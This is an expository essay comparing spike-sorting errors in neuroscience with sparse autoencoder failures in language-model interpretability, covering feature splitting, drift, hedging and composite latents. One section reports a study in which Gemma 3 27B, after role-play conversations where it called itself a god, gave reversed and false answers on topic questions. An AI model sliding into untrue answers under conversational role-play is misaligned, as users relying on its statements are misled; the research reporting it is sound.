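In *Accuracy of Tetrode Spike Separation*, Harris, Henze and colleagues (2000) counted sorting errors directly. They recorded from 33 hippocampal neurons in 30 anaesthetised rats, using a glass pipette inside each cell, which registered every spike, and a tetrode (a bundle of four wires) outside it. For the error analysis, they chose six sessions from three of those neurons. To study bursts, they injected current pulses that made a cell fire at about 200 spikes a second for 40 milliseconds.

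Background noise alone closely predicted the shape of the cluster for a cell that did not burst, and about 98% of that cell's spikes fitted a Gaussian distribution. The prediction failed for the bursting cell because its spikes shrank on all four wires at once during a burst, which stretched the cluster along the direction of falling amplitude.

Nine people then sorted the sessions by drawing boundaries around clusters on two-dimensional plots. Harris and colleagues measured the share of each cluster's spikes that came from elsewhere and the share of the cell's spikes that the cluster missed. Both error rates typically fell between 0 and 30%. One operator divided the bursting cell into a cluster of early spikes and a cluster of late ones. The cluster listed in the results was 98% correct but missed 67% of the cell's spikes, for an agreement score of about 0.32. Harris and colleagues left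 this case, the clearest example of a burst split, out of the bursting cell's average error rates.

AutoClass, a general-purpose clustering program, made the same kind of mistake in the bursting session, where three of its nine clusters came from the one cell. One contained the larger, earlier spikes, and the other two appeared to contain later ones. After a person merged the three, only 1.4% of the spikes in the merged cluster did not belong to the cell, and only 5.9% of the cell's spikes were missing. Across all six sessions, this combination of program and person had error rates between 0 and 8%. Harris and colleagues' claim that it outperformed every human operator in every session is nearly right. The exception is the session with the largest spikes, where one operator had error rates of 1.4% and 1.3%, compared with 0% and 3.5% for the combined method.

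The effect of bursts on the overall error rates is less clear. AutoClass also divided cells too finely in the other five sessions, though the problem was most noticeable with bursting. Harris and colleagues also recorded the bursting cell in a session that they did not label as bursting, when its spikes were about the same size. The operators missed an average of 17.5% of its spikes in that session and 16.2% in the bursting one. Wrongly included spikes were more common in the bursting session (11.7%, compared with 0.8%), but much of the increase came from a single operator with a rate of 43%. The recordings show how a burst can cause one neuron to be split, and that both a person and a program made this error. With only three neurons and artificially induced bursts, they cannot show how often this happens in ordinary recordings.

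More recording sites make it easier to tell neighbouring cells apart. Harris and colleagues estimated that even the best single wire would typically give about twice the error rate of a full tetrode. But extra sites do not make one cell's spikes more alike. In a set of paired recordings with Neuropixels probes in the cortex of anaesthetised rats, researchers measured how much each cell's spikes varied, using the nine cells whose spikes stood out best. They excluded spikes distorted by other cells and allowed for slow changes, including any caused by drift. The standard deviation of spike height was still about 12.5% of the mean, and that of spike width was about 25%. Some of this variation is background noise. A sorter has to tolerate this much variation within one neuron, but the study's figures do not measure how often sorters fail to do so.

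### How researchers detect a split feature

Researchers first noticed feature splitting by comparing SAEs of different sizes. Chanin and colleagues devised a way to detect it within a single SAE, using a property they could label, the first letter of a token. Most of their tests used Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models.

One of these SAEs, trained on layer 0, has about 16,000 latents, of which about 105 fire on a typical token. Two of the SAE's latents match "starts with L". Latent 7112 appears to fire on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Neither detects the letter well by itself, but together they cover both forms.

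To find such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues first train a classifier to recognise a given first letter from the SAE's latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. They rank the latents by the size of the remaining weights. They then train a new classifier on the top latent alone, another on the top two, and so on up to fifteen, and calculate the F1 score of each. If going from $k$ latents to $k+1$ raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of a split. F1 jumps for "L" when the second latent is added, but stays almost flat for "N". They chose the threshold after looking at examples like "L", in which the jump was between 0.05 and 0.1. Splits were more common in SAEs that allow fewer latents to fire at once.

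The threshold limits how small a fragment the test can find. Suppose two latents make no false detections and together cover every case of a letter. If the larger one covers a share $r$ of the cases, its F1 is $2r/(1+r)$, and adding the other raises the score to 1. The gain is

$$1 - \frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

which exceeds 0.03 only if $r$ is below about 0.94. A latent that takes over 5% of the cases would therefore go unnoticed. The 0.2 cut-off for redundant units in spike sorting misses even larger fragments.

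The same test would work on a split neuron. In the earlier 700-to-300 split, adding the smaller unit to the larger raises F1 from 0.82 to 1. But for the neuron, the second electrode determines which spikes belong together, whereas for the SAE, the researcher's label determines which tokens do. If Chanin and colleagues had labelled tokens that start with an uppercase "L", latent 7657 might have matched the label by itself, and the test would have found no split in the same SAE. A jump in F1 therefore shows only that two latents together cover a category the researcher chose.

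### Why training can favour a split

The case of "L" leaves open the possibility that an SAE splits a latent only when the model makes a finer distinction. A small calculation shows that this need not be so. Suppose a model has a feature whose direction is the unit vector $d$. Whenever the feature is present, the activation is

$$a = d + n\,u$$

where $u$ is a direction perpendicular to $d$, and $n$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise has no subgroups and no meaning for the model. Let the SAE be a TopK SAE that can use only one latent per activation.

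A single latent pointing along $d$ leaves an average squared error of $\sigma^2$. Now give the SAE two latents, tilted by an angle $\theta$ to either side of $d$. One fires when the noise is positive and the other when it is negative. The average error becomes

$$E(\theta) = \sigma^2\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta - 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma\,\sin\theta\cos\theta$$

At $\theta = 0$ this equals $\sigma^2$, and it falls as soon as the latents begin to tilt. If $\sigma$ is 0.3, the error drops from 0.09 to about 0.03 at the best angle, about 14 degrees. Sparsity stays the same because only one latent fires at a time. The formula gives the average over the whole distribution, so unlimited training data would not remove the advantage. Two latents therefore give a lower training loss than one, even though there is only one feature.

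The SAE's objective can favour using a second latent to split a common feature over using it to learn a rare feature that the SAE has missed. If the common feature is present on 20% of tokens, splitting it reduces the average error by about 0.012 per token. Learning a feature of the same strength that appears on 1% of tokens, never together with the first, would reduce it by about 0.010.

The calculation shows only that such splits are possible, because real SAEs usually let dozens of latents fire at once and noise in a real model may point in many directions. But since they are possible, a split alone is not evidence of finer structure in the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that an SAE can do well on the usual evaluations while dividing one of the network's features among several latents.

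In spike sorting, too, two templates always fit a noisy cluster at least as well as one, so sorters need a rule for when to stop dividing clusters. MountainSort, for example, would keep a Gaussian cluster whole because the cluster has only one peak. Standard SAE training has no equivalent rule and puts any spare latents wherever they reduce the loss.

The causes of the two errors are also most alike here. In a burst, a neuron's signal varies more than the sorter's model allows, so the sorter uses a second template to cover the variation. In the calculation, a feature's signal varies in a way that one latent cannot reproduce, so a second latent covers the variation. However, the cell's recovery physically explains the variation in a burst, and a sorter can be given a formula for it, while nobody has a comparable formula for how a feature's activation should vary.

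### Which splits are errors

The early and late spikes of a burst are different, and Fee and colleagues suggest that changes in a cell's waveform might reveal changes in its state. The split is therefore not arbitrary, and someone studying bursts might want to keep the two groups apart. It is still an error, because the pipette shows that both groups came from the same cell.

A real difference between two latents therefore does not establish that they are two features. Uppercase and lowercase letters differ, but so do early and late spikes from the same neuron. The latents are separate features if the model treats the two cases as separate properties rather than as two forms of one. For "L", the text that activates each latent shows what it responds to but not how later layers use it. A researcher could test this by replacing one latent's direction with the other's and checking whether the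 model's output changes. If the latents came from noise, as in the calculation, the swap should make little difference. If the model uses capitalisation, for instance to predict that a name will follow, the swap should matter. Bricken and colleagues' separate latents for "the" in mathematics and in machine learning seem to be a case where the swap would matter, because they favoured different next words.

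If features are real, the split in the calculation is an error, since one feature has two latents and neither points in its true direction. The nine latents for coloured shapes in Leask and colleagues' illustration are also errors. The two "L" latents may be correct, because the model could have a feature for each form of the letter. But it could instead have one feature for the letter and another for capitalisation, and then the two latents would be combinations, like "blue square". The F1 test cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the two latents would jointly detect "starts with L" in both cases.

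If there is no correct set of features, none of these verdicts applies, but a researcher could still call two latents redundant if swapping them changed nothing. Some features are continuous, such as the curve for time of day. The waveforms of a bursting neuron also lie along a continuous path, which Fee and colleagues described with a single formula, yet they all come from one neuron. Continuity makes it hard to choose how many pieces to divide the path into, but the pieces can still have a single source. For a language model, researchers would need some other reason to treat all the latents along a curve as one feature, such as evidence that later layers use the curve as a whole.

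If the right set depends on the purpose, the "L" latents need not be a problem. Chanin and colleagues point out that both are easy to identify, so a researcher who wants to detect the letter can combine them. A researcher who cares about capitalisation would be worse off with only one. Even the split caused by noise may be harmless if the researcher finds both halves.

The practical danger is that a researcher finds only one of the latents. Somebody who found latent 7112 first and read it as a detector for the letter "L" would miss the uppercase tokens, much as the operator's cluster left out two-thirds of the bursting cell's spikes. They would be wrong about what the latent covers whether or not the model has a single feature for "L".

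## Probe drift and changes in what a feature looks like

A probe in the brain rarely stays still relative to the tissue. When it moves, a neuron's spikes get larger on the channels that are now closer and smaller on the others. One cell can then look like two, one recorded early and one recorded late, although the cell itself has not changed. A language model's features can also look different late in a conversation or after further training, but it is harder to tell there whether the same feature looks different or the model now represents something else.

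### How movement breaks up a neuron

Suppose three channels sit 20 micrometres apart along the probe, and a spike's height falls by 40% with every 20 micrometres of distance from the cell. A neuron that is level with the first channel produces heights of 100, 60 and 36 microvolts. If the probe slips so that the neuron is level with the second channel, the heights become 60, 100 and 60. If each spike's three heights are plotted as a point in three dimensions, the spikes from before and after the slip are about 61 microvolts apart. If noise scatters each height by 10 microvolts, a clustering method will find two separate groups.

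A neighbouring neuron makes the problem worse if it starts level with the second channel. Its early spikes then have heights of 60, 100 and 60, the same as the first neuron's late spikes, and after the slip its heights become 36, 60 and 100. A sorter that ignores time therefore produces three units from two neurons, and the middle unit mixes the first neuron's late spikes with the second neuron's early spikes.

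If each neuron fires 1,000 spikes at a steady rate and the slip comes 40% of the way through, the middle unit contains 600 spikes from the first neuron and 400 from the second. Its agreement scores with them are 0.43 and 0.25, so it counts as over-merged. The first neuron's other unit scores 0.4. No unit reaches the 0.5 needed to match the first neuron, even though the sorter detected every spike.

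In a burst split, both units fire throughout the recording, but after a slip one unit stops as the other starts. An experimenter could mistake this for one cell falling silent and another becoming active, and might attribute the change to learning.

### Moving the recording or moving the templates

A sorter usually estimates the movement before correcting for drift. *Localizing spike sources for improved registration, spike-sorting, and decoding* (Boussard, 2024) describes a method that treats the spike heights along the probe as an image and calculates how far the image from one moment must slide to line up with the image from another. This works because movement shifts many neurons together. Boussard helped extend the method into DREDge, a program that estimates motion for several types of probe and several species.

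Once the sorter has estimated the drift, it can shift the recorded traces to compensate. It replaces each voltage sample with a weighted average of samples from neighbouring channels, which approximates what a stationary probe would have recorded. The later steps can then proceed as if the probe had not moved.

A sorter can instead leave the recording unchanged and shift the templates. It calculates what each template would look like at many positions and uses the version that fits the probe's current position. Templates are averages, so they are smoother than the raw traces, and the sorter can calculate the shifted versions in advance with a slower but better method. DARTsort, which Boussard helped build, models how each unit's waveform changes with motion in this way. On synthetic data, it outperformed Kilosort 2.5, an established sorter that shifts the traces.

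Some sorters avoid estimating a continuous path for the probe's movement. *SpikeSift* (Georgiadis and Petrantonakis, 2025) cuts the recording at the moments when spike heights change most, sorts each piece separately, and links units across the cuts by their pattern of spike heights across channels. Shorter pieces contain less drift but also fewer spikes from quiet neurons, which makes those neurons harder to cluster.

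### How much the corrections recover

In a 2026 benchmark, Garcia and colleagues measured how much drift degrades each step of sorting. They simulated ten-minute recordings from a 384-channel probe surrounded by 500 neurons, which fired between 0.1 and 30 times a second. Each recording had a static version and one in which all the neurons moved together along a random path. The researchers estimated this motion with DREDge and shifted the traces to undo it. The cells and their activity were identical in both versions, so any difference in the results came from the movement or its correction.

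They first tested clustering alone, giving four methods the true time of every spike. Even on static recordings, the best method found only about 420 of the 500 neurons. Most of the missed neurons had small spikes, while low firing rates mattered less. All four methods did much worse on the motion-corrected recordings. Methods that cluster spikes separately in small regions of the probe declined the most, including the one used in Kilosort4, arguably the most widely used modern sorter. A method that clusters the whole probe at once declined less, as did methods that discard very small clusters.

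For complete sorters, too, motion correction left fewer well-detected units. It also increased the number of false positives, especially for Kilosort4 and a partial copy of it that Garcia and colleagues built from their own components. They also counted redundant and over-merged units, but based their conclusions on the well-detected units and false positives.

Small fragments of a split neuron also count as false positives, so more false positives do not necessarily mean that the sorters created more units from noise. Garcia and colleagues give this explanation for their copy of Kilosort4, which leaves more fragments because it lacks the original's final round of clustering.

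Template matching also got worse. Garcia and colleagues gave four matching algorithms the correct templates, so clustering errors could not affect the result. All four performed well on static recordings, except for neurons with small spikes, but much worse on motion-corrected recordings.

Poor sorting after drift correction has been attributed to interpolation, which shifts the traces by averaging across channels. This averaging blurs the signal, and template matching is sensitive to slight mismatches. DREDge estimated the motion accurately, and earlier work had found that drift still made sorting much worse even when the sorter received the true motion.

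To test this diagnosis, they ran one matching algorithm under five conditions:

| Recording | Templates or correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Templates estimated from the data | Highest |
| Static | True templates | About the same |
| Drifting | Traces shifted | Lowest |
| Drifting | Templates shifted, in steps of 1 micrometre | About the same as shifting the traces |
| Drifting | True template for each neuron's position at every moment | Between the static and corrected results |

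Shifting the templates has theoretical advantages but worked no better than shifting the traces. The true drifting templates, which no real experiment could provide, did better than both but still fell short of the static result. Since these templates involve no interpolation, interpolation causes some of the loss but not all of it. One possible reason for the rest is that a moving neuron spends part of the recording further from the nearest channel, where its spikes are harder to distinguish from noise. No correction could fully restore those spikes. Garcia and colleagues advise experimenters to minimise drift while they record.

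The benchmark also produced a new sorter, Lupin, which combines the components that performed best at each step. It was more accurate than Kilosort4 on both static and motion-corrected recordings, and it ran faster without needing a graphics processor. However, Garcia and colleagues chose Lupin's components on the same kind of simulated data they used for the final comparison, which gives Lupin an advantage. The simulated motion was also the same at every depth, and the noise was simpler than in real tissue. Lupin's accuracy dropped about as sharply as the other sorters' did when the neurons moved, so choosing better components did not solve drift.

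### Changes along a text

Researchers can read a language model's activations exactly, so nothing in an SAE corresponds to a slipping probe. A latent is the counterpart of a fixed template, since its encoder and decoder do not change after training. If the model's direction for a feature changed, the latent would fit it less well, much as a fixed template fits a neuron less well when the probe drifts. But a latent's firing can also change because the feature occurs more or less often, which is not drift.

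Even the topic of the text can change a comparison between latents. Suvorikova and colleagues measured how much the firing of latents differed between SAEs with different random starting points. In a very small model, this difference was 2.6% greater on stories about families than on stories about animals, with the same model and SAEs. About 64% of the gap between topics came from changes in how much each latent contributed to the total activity. In three larger models, with ten SAEs each, they found no clear gap between the topics. Researchers looking for changes in a model therefore need to compare its activations on the same text.

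Position within a text has a larger effect. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many dimensions a model's activations occupy at each position. The number rose steadily through the text, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data built to have the same statistics at every position. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation.

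Standard SAE training does not allow for this, because the sparsity penalty is computed separately for each token and then summed. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that the latents on one token are independent of those on the next, and that the number of latents needed follows the same distribution throughout the text.

They also prove that limiting the number of active latents can break up a smooth structure. Suppose the activations near some point lie on a smooth $m$-dimensional surface, and the SAE can use $K$ latents at a time. If $K \le m$ and the reconstruction is accurate, the SAE must use different sets of latents for some points that are close together. Similarly, when a neuron moves past the probe, a sorter with fixed templates turns a smooth change into a series of jumps from one template to the next. In the SAE, the jumps can occur even if the surface never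 moves.

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a remainder, and requires only the remainder to be sparse. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs did. Its predicted part matched the similarity patterns in the slowly changing part of the activations more closely than ordinary SAEs did, scoring 0.75 compared with about 0.35, where 1 means identical patterns. The method worked less well in a late layer of a Llama model, and Lubana and colleagues present it as a first example rather than a finished tool.

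Like DARTsort, this method models expected change instead of treating it as noise. But none of these measurements shows that a feature's direction moved. More features may instead become active as a model processes more text, just as more neurons may start firing near a stationary probe.

### Changes during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a single direction more closely. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with each possible answer filled in, and trained a classifier on the model's activations to separate correct from incorrect answers. Some training examples followed a prompt that told the model to answer everything wrongly, so that the direction would track the truth rather than whichever answer the prompt called for.

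They then replayed conversations to the model and applied the same classifier at different points. For a set of questions $q_i$, with correct answers $a_i^+$ and incorrect answers $a_i^-$, they calculated

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the classifier's score. A positive margin means that correct answers generally score higher, and a negative margin means that the order has reversed.

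One conversation was about whether the AI was conscious. In another, the AI described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. In both cases, the margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic but changed little for general science questions. The model's answers changed similarly. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

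When the model argued both sides of a debate about AI consciousness, the margin swung back and forth as the model switched roles. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

When a probe moves, neighbouring neurons shift together, and sorters use this shared shift to detect the motion. Here, some answers reversed and others did not, so the direction for truth probably did not rotate as a whole. More likely, the direction stayed fixed and the model moved certain answers to the other side of it. Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model was playing a role. The equivalent in spike sorting would be a neuron changing when it fires, and a drift correction that removed the change would erase a real result.

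Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues fits this explanation less well. They found a related direction in the model's activations just before it answered, and pushed the activations along it. With no earlier conversation, this made the model more likely to say yes, but after the chakra conversation it made the model more likely to say no. On the consciousness questions, the effect stayed much the same. How a model uses a direction may therefore depend on the context, at least in some conversations. They tested only a few conversations and did not establish the mechanism. They did not test SAEs, but they warn that a latent's meaning may also change during a conversation.

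### Changes during training

Further training changes the model's weights, so features could move in a way closer to probe drift. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and passed activations from before and after training through the same SAEs, which Google had trained on the original model. The table gives the cosine similarities after 2,000 training examples for the task with the largest change, which was judging how two sentences relate logically. A value of 1 means no change in direction.

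| Layer | Raw activations | Latents of the largest SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Chopra takes the difference between the columns as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of what the model represents. But the raw similarity may be high because the activations share a large constant component. Suppose 90% of an activation's squared length comes from a component that is the same for every token and survives fine-tuning. If the rest has a similarity of $c$, the overall similarity is $0.9 + 0.1c$, and a value of 0.96 implies that $c$ is only 0.6. An SAE can remove a constant component with its learned offset, so the latents could have a similarity of around 0.6 even if the change was not concentrated in particular features.

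*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports a more concentrated change, in which fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems mainly affected a small subset of latents. The two results are compatible because cosine similarity depends most on the strongest latents, so it can fall a long way when only a few of them change.

*From Weights to Features* (2026) defines a feature's drift as the average size of the change in a latent's firing, using a frozen SAE as the coordinate system. This measure shows which latents have changed, but it does not distinguish a feature that has moved from one the model uses more or less than before.

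Crosscoders come closer to templates that move. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two or more models at once, with a separate decoder direction for each latent in each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares the lengths of a latent's two directions, $d^{\text{base}}$ in the original model and $d^{\text{ft}}$ in the fine-tuned one:

$$R = \frac{\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{ft}}\rVert}$$

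A value near 0.5 means both models share the latent, and a value near 1 means it belongs only to the original model. The ratio doesn't measure the angle between the directions, so the angle has to be checked separately to detect a feature that has rotated without changing length.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, did track direction. They trained a series of SAEs on successive checkpoints of a model (copies saved during its training), starting each SAE from the previous one so that latents kept their numbers. The latents' directions kept moving after their meanings had become recognisable, and settled only late in training. Some latents changed meaning while keeping the same number, just as a sorter that links units across segments can give the same label to different neurons.

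He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found a way to measure one kind of movement separately. A language model's last layer produces an activation $h$, and the model scores each possible next token by multiplying $h$ by that token's output weights $w$. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

$$\Delta(h \cdot w) = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w$$

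The first term comes from a change in the activation, the second from a change in the output weights, and the third from both together. To separate them, He and colleagues combined the activation from one checkpoint with the output weights from another. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early Pythia-1B activation gave "is" a higher score than "are" with the output weights from the same checkpoint. With the final output weights, the same activation gave "are" the higher score, so it already contained information that the early output weights could not use.

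He and colleagues also varied the learning rate of the output weights in small models. A higher rate made this gap close sooner and had little effect on the final training loss, though each model was trained only once. Changing the rate resembles deliberately moving the probe but not the neuron. The analogy is imperfect because the output weights are part of the model, so changing them changes its predictions, whereas moving a probe should not change what the neuron signals.

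### When a change would count as drift

A change in a language model would be drift in the neuroscientists' sense if the features stayed the same and only their coordinates changed. This is possible in principle at the last layer. If training applied the same rotation $Q$ to every activation and to all the output weights, the scores, and therefore the model's behavior, would not change, because $(Qh)\cdot(Qw) = h\cdot w$. But an SAE trained on the old activations would produce different latents.

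This cannot happen within a conversation, because the weights are fixed. If the last-layer activations rotated on their own, the model's scores would generally change too. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found are therefore better treated as changes in what the model is doing than as measurement errors to correct.

After fine-tuning, researchers could test for drift by finding the single rotation that best maps the new activations onto the old ones and then applying the old SAE. If most latents then behaved as before, their features had probably just moved. Any that still behaved differently would be candidates for a real change in what the model represents. Because rotating a complete activation vector loses no information, this correction would avoid one of the problems that Garcia and colleagues identified in spike sorting, where the sorter has to guess the voltage between channels.

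But the rotation would be much harder to estimate than a probe's movement. When the whole probe moves together, one number describes its position at each moment. A rotation of Gemma 3 1B's activations, which have 1,152 entries, has 662,976 adjustable numbers. With that much freedom, the fit could make a real change look like a rotation, so researchers would need to check it on text they had not used for fitting.

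## Several neurons in one unit and several features in one latent

A sorter can put two neurons in the same unit even if the probe stays still, usually because their spikes look alike. SAEs also produce latents that combine several features, but those features need not be similar. They often end up in one latent because they tend to occur together in text.

### Why sorters merge neurons

Many cells near an electrode produce spikes of about the same size. *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* (Pedreira, Martinez and colleagues, 2012) estimates their number by assuming that a spike's height falls with the square of the distance from the cell, and that a cell 50 micrometres away produces a spike of about 60 microvolts. In a rat's hippocampus, which has about 300,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, more than 30 neurons should produce spikes between 60 and 70 microvolts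 high, and about 10 should produce spikes between 100 and 110.

If noise gives each neuron's spike heights a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, two neurons in the same band are at most one standard deviation apart, so their spikes form a cluster with a single peak. Differences in spike shape, or in height across several channels, can still separate the two neurons. But neighbouring neurons have similar heights on every channel, so their templates are similar.

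Spikes from neurons about 50 to 140 micrometres from the electrode stand out from the noise but are too small to assign to individual neurons. At the same density, this zone would contain over 3,000 neurons. Their spikes usually end up in one mixed cluster, which neuroscientists call multiunit activity. Experimenters can use this cluster if they label it as mixed, but it is a merge error if the sorter reports it as one neuron. The experimenter may notice the merge because some of the spikes are too close together in time for a single cell to have fired them.

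### How many neurons one electrode can separate

Pedreira and colleagues tested how well spike sorting works as the number of neurons grows. They simulated 95 ten-minute recordings from a single electrode, five for each number of neurons from 2 to 20. The neurons' waveforms came from a library of 594 average spikes recorded in monkeys, and each neuron fired between 0.1 and 2 times a second. The recordings also contained background noise and multiunit activity from 20 more distant cells. Without knowing the answers, three experts sorted every recording with a program called Wave_clus and adjusted its output by hand where it looked wrong.

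A neuron counted as found if a unit contained at least half of the neuron's spikes and at least half of that unit's spikes came from the neuron. Any other unit counted as a false positive. The table gives averages over the three experts.

| Neurons simulated | Neurons found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 2.5 |

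The number of neurons found levelled off at about 8 to 10. With 20 neurons, the experts reported only about 11 units in total, so splitting cannot explain the shortfall. Undetected spikes cannot explain it either, because even the smallest neuron's spikes were nine times the standard deviation of the background noise. Pedreira and colleagues conclude that the experts had mostly grouped two or more neurons into one unit. They got very similar results when they ran the same recordings through another sorting program, KlustaKwik.

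In one recording with six neurons, an expert reported four units. Three each matched one neuron, and the fourth contained the other three, whose waveforms overlapped so much that they looked like a single cluster. When Pedreira and colleagues sorted only the spikes from those three neurons, the program separated them correctly, so the merge depended partly on what else was in the recording. This is probably because the program describes every spike with the same few numbers, which are chosen to capture the main differences across the whole recording and may not distinguish three similar neurons.

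This also disadvantages quiet neurons, because busy neurons contribute most of the spikes and so most influence which differences count. In the crowded recordings, the experts missed about 80% of the neurons that fired less than once every two seconds, but only about 50% of the others.

There were probably more merges than these results show. Under the 50% rule, the earlier 600-to-400 merge would count as finding the first neuron, and a neuron can count as found with an agreement score as low as 0.33. The simulations also left out overlapping spikes, which would have made sorting harder.

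On the other hand, sorting is harder with one electrode, because extra contacts can undo a merge by revealing differences between waveforms that don't show up on fewer contacts. Pedreira and colleagues describe a recording from a 54-contact probe in which sorting with only four neighbouring contacts gave 8 units and sorting with all of them gave 10. Seven units were the same both times, and the eighth was actually three separate neurons. Extra contacts help less with small spikes. In Garcia and colleagues' simulations of a 384-channel probe, most of the neurons that clustering missed had small spikes.

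### Why an SAE may learn combinations

A composite latent is one whose direction combines several features. Some composite latents fire when any one of their features is present, like a merged unit, which contains spikes from two cells whether or not the cells fire together. Others, such as the latent for a blue square, fire only when the features are present together.

Till (2024) explains in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* how a sparsity penalty can favour latents for combinations of features, such as "blue square". Suppose a model has three features with perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 whenever they occur. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. An SAE with three latents could learn one latent per feature. Or it could leave out feature 3 and learn one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the pair.

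When features 1 and 2 occur together, two separate latents incur a penalty of $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to $\sqrt{2}\lambda$. Leaving out feature 3 adds a squared error of 1 whenever it occurs but saves a penalty of $\lambda$. If $p_{12}$ is how often the pair occurs and $p_3$ is how often feature 3 occurs, then learning the pair gives a lower loss when

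$$(2-\sqrt{2})\,\lambda\,p_{12} > (1-\lambda)\,p_3$$

This ignores the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the pair has to be about 15 times as common as feature 3. Word and topic frequencies vary by much more than that.

Till doubts that a larger SAE would be enough to fix this. If features 1 and 2 vary in strength, the SAE can use the extra latents to represent the same pair in different proportions. Till also suggests that this process largely explains feature splitting. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose would then combine a feature for the word with a feature for the context, making it both a fragment of "the" and a merge of the two features.

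Anders, Neo and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024). The data had two sets of two features, like two shapes and two colours, and every example contained one feature from each set. They trained a small network to store the four features in two dimensions, then trained SAEs on its activations. The SAEs mostly learned pairs of features, and did so even more cleanly when the strengths of the two features varied independently.

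Readers objected that this was no failure, because the features never appeared alone. Nothing in the activations therefore distinguished the four original directions, and the pairs described the data more naturally. Anders accepted this for the dataset in which the paired features always had equal strengths. Another test avoided much of the problem because 75% of its examples contained a single feature. The SAEs then found the original features more often, but some still learned pairs, and no setting of the learning rate or the penalty reliably prevented it. This supports Till's argument, but the test had only two dimensions and four features, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens in a language model.

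### When the dictionary is too small

Reconstruction error can also cause features to mix, even without a sparsity penalty. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the latent matched feature 1 exactly. But when feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, the latent's direction also included a component of feature 2, about a quarter as large as its component of feature 1.

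A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Let $p$ be how often feature 1 occurs alone and $q$ how often the two occur together. If the latent's encoder and decoder both point at an angle $\varphi$ from feature 1 towards feature 2, the average squared error is

$$E(\varphi) = p\,\sin^2\varphi + q\,(1-\sin 2\varphi)$$

The error is lowest where $\tan 2\varphi = 2q/p$, so the best angle is zero only when $q$ is zero. In the experiment, $p$ was 0.20 and $q$ was 0.05, which gives a best angle of about 13 degrees. At that angle, the second component is 0.24 times the first, and the error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. The latent represents feature 1 slightly worse but represents some of feature 2. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging.

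A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because feature 2 never occurs without feature 1 and so the mixed latent fires no more often than a pure one would. If feature 2 sometimes occurs alone but is more common alongside feature 1, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If the two features tend to avoid each other, the latent acquires a negative component of feature 2. SAEs with a latent for each feature recovered both kinds of correlated features correctly. (With strictly hierarchical features, a second latent leads to absorption instead.)

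Real SAEs almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, so Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm. To measure it in Gemma 2 2B, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, and they trained a copy without the added latents on the same text. If an old latent had been hedging, its direction should lose the part that a new latent now represents. They measured how far the old latents had moved along the directions of the new ones and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

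The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank as the SAEs grew but was still above zero at 65,536. In one example, the added latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links. The general measurement may overstate hedging somewhat. Trained latents share many directions with one another that random vectors do not, so some of the movement could have other causes.

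Hedging occurs when a small SAE mixes features because it has too few latents, whereas a large SAE can use its spare latents to represent the combinations Till describes. There may be no size that avoids both problems.

### Comparing SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues ran two experiments to find out what larger SAEs add. In the first, called stitching, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the stitched SAE represents the same information twice, and the new latent should replace an old one instead.

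"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so the paper used cosine similarity to predict which latents from a larger SAE would improve the reconstruction when added to a smaller one. In the GPT-2 SAEs, latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve it. For Gemma Scope, the threshold was 0.4.

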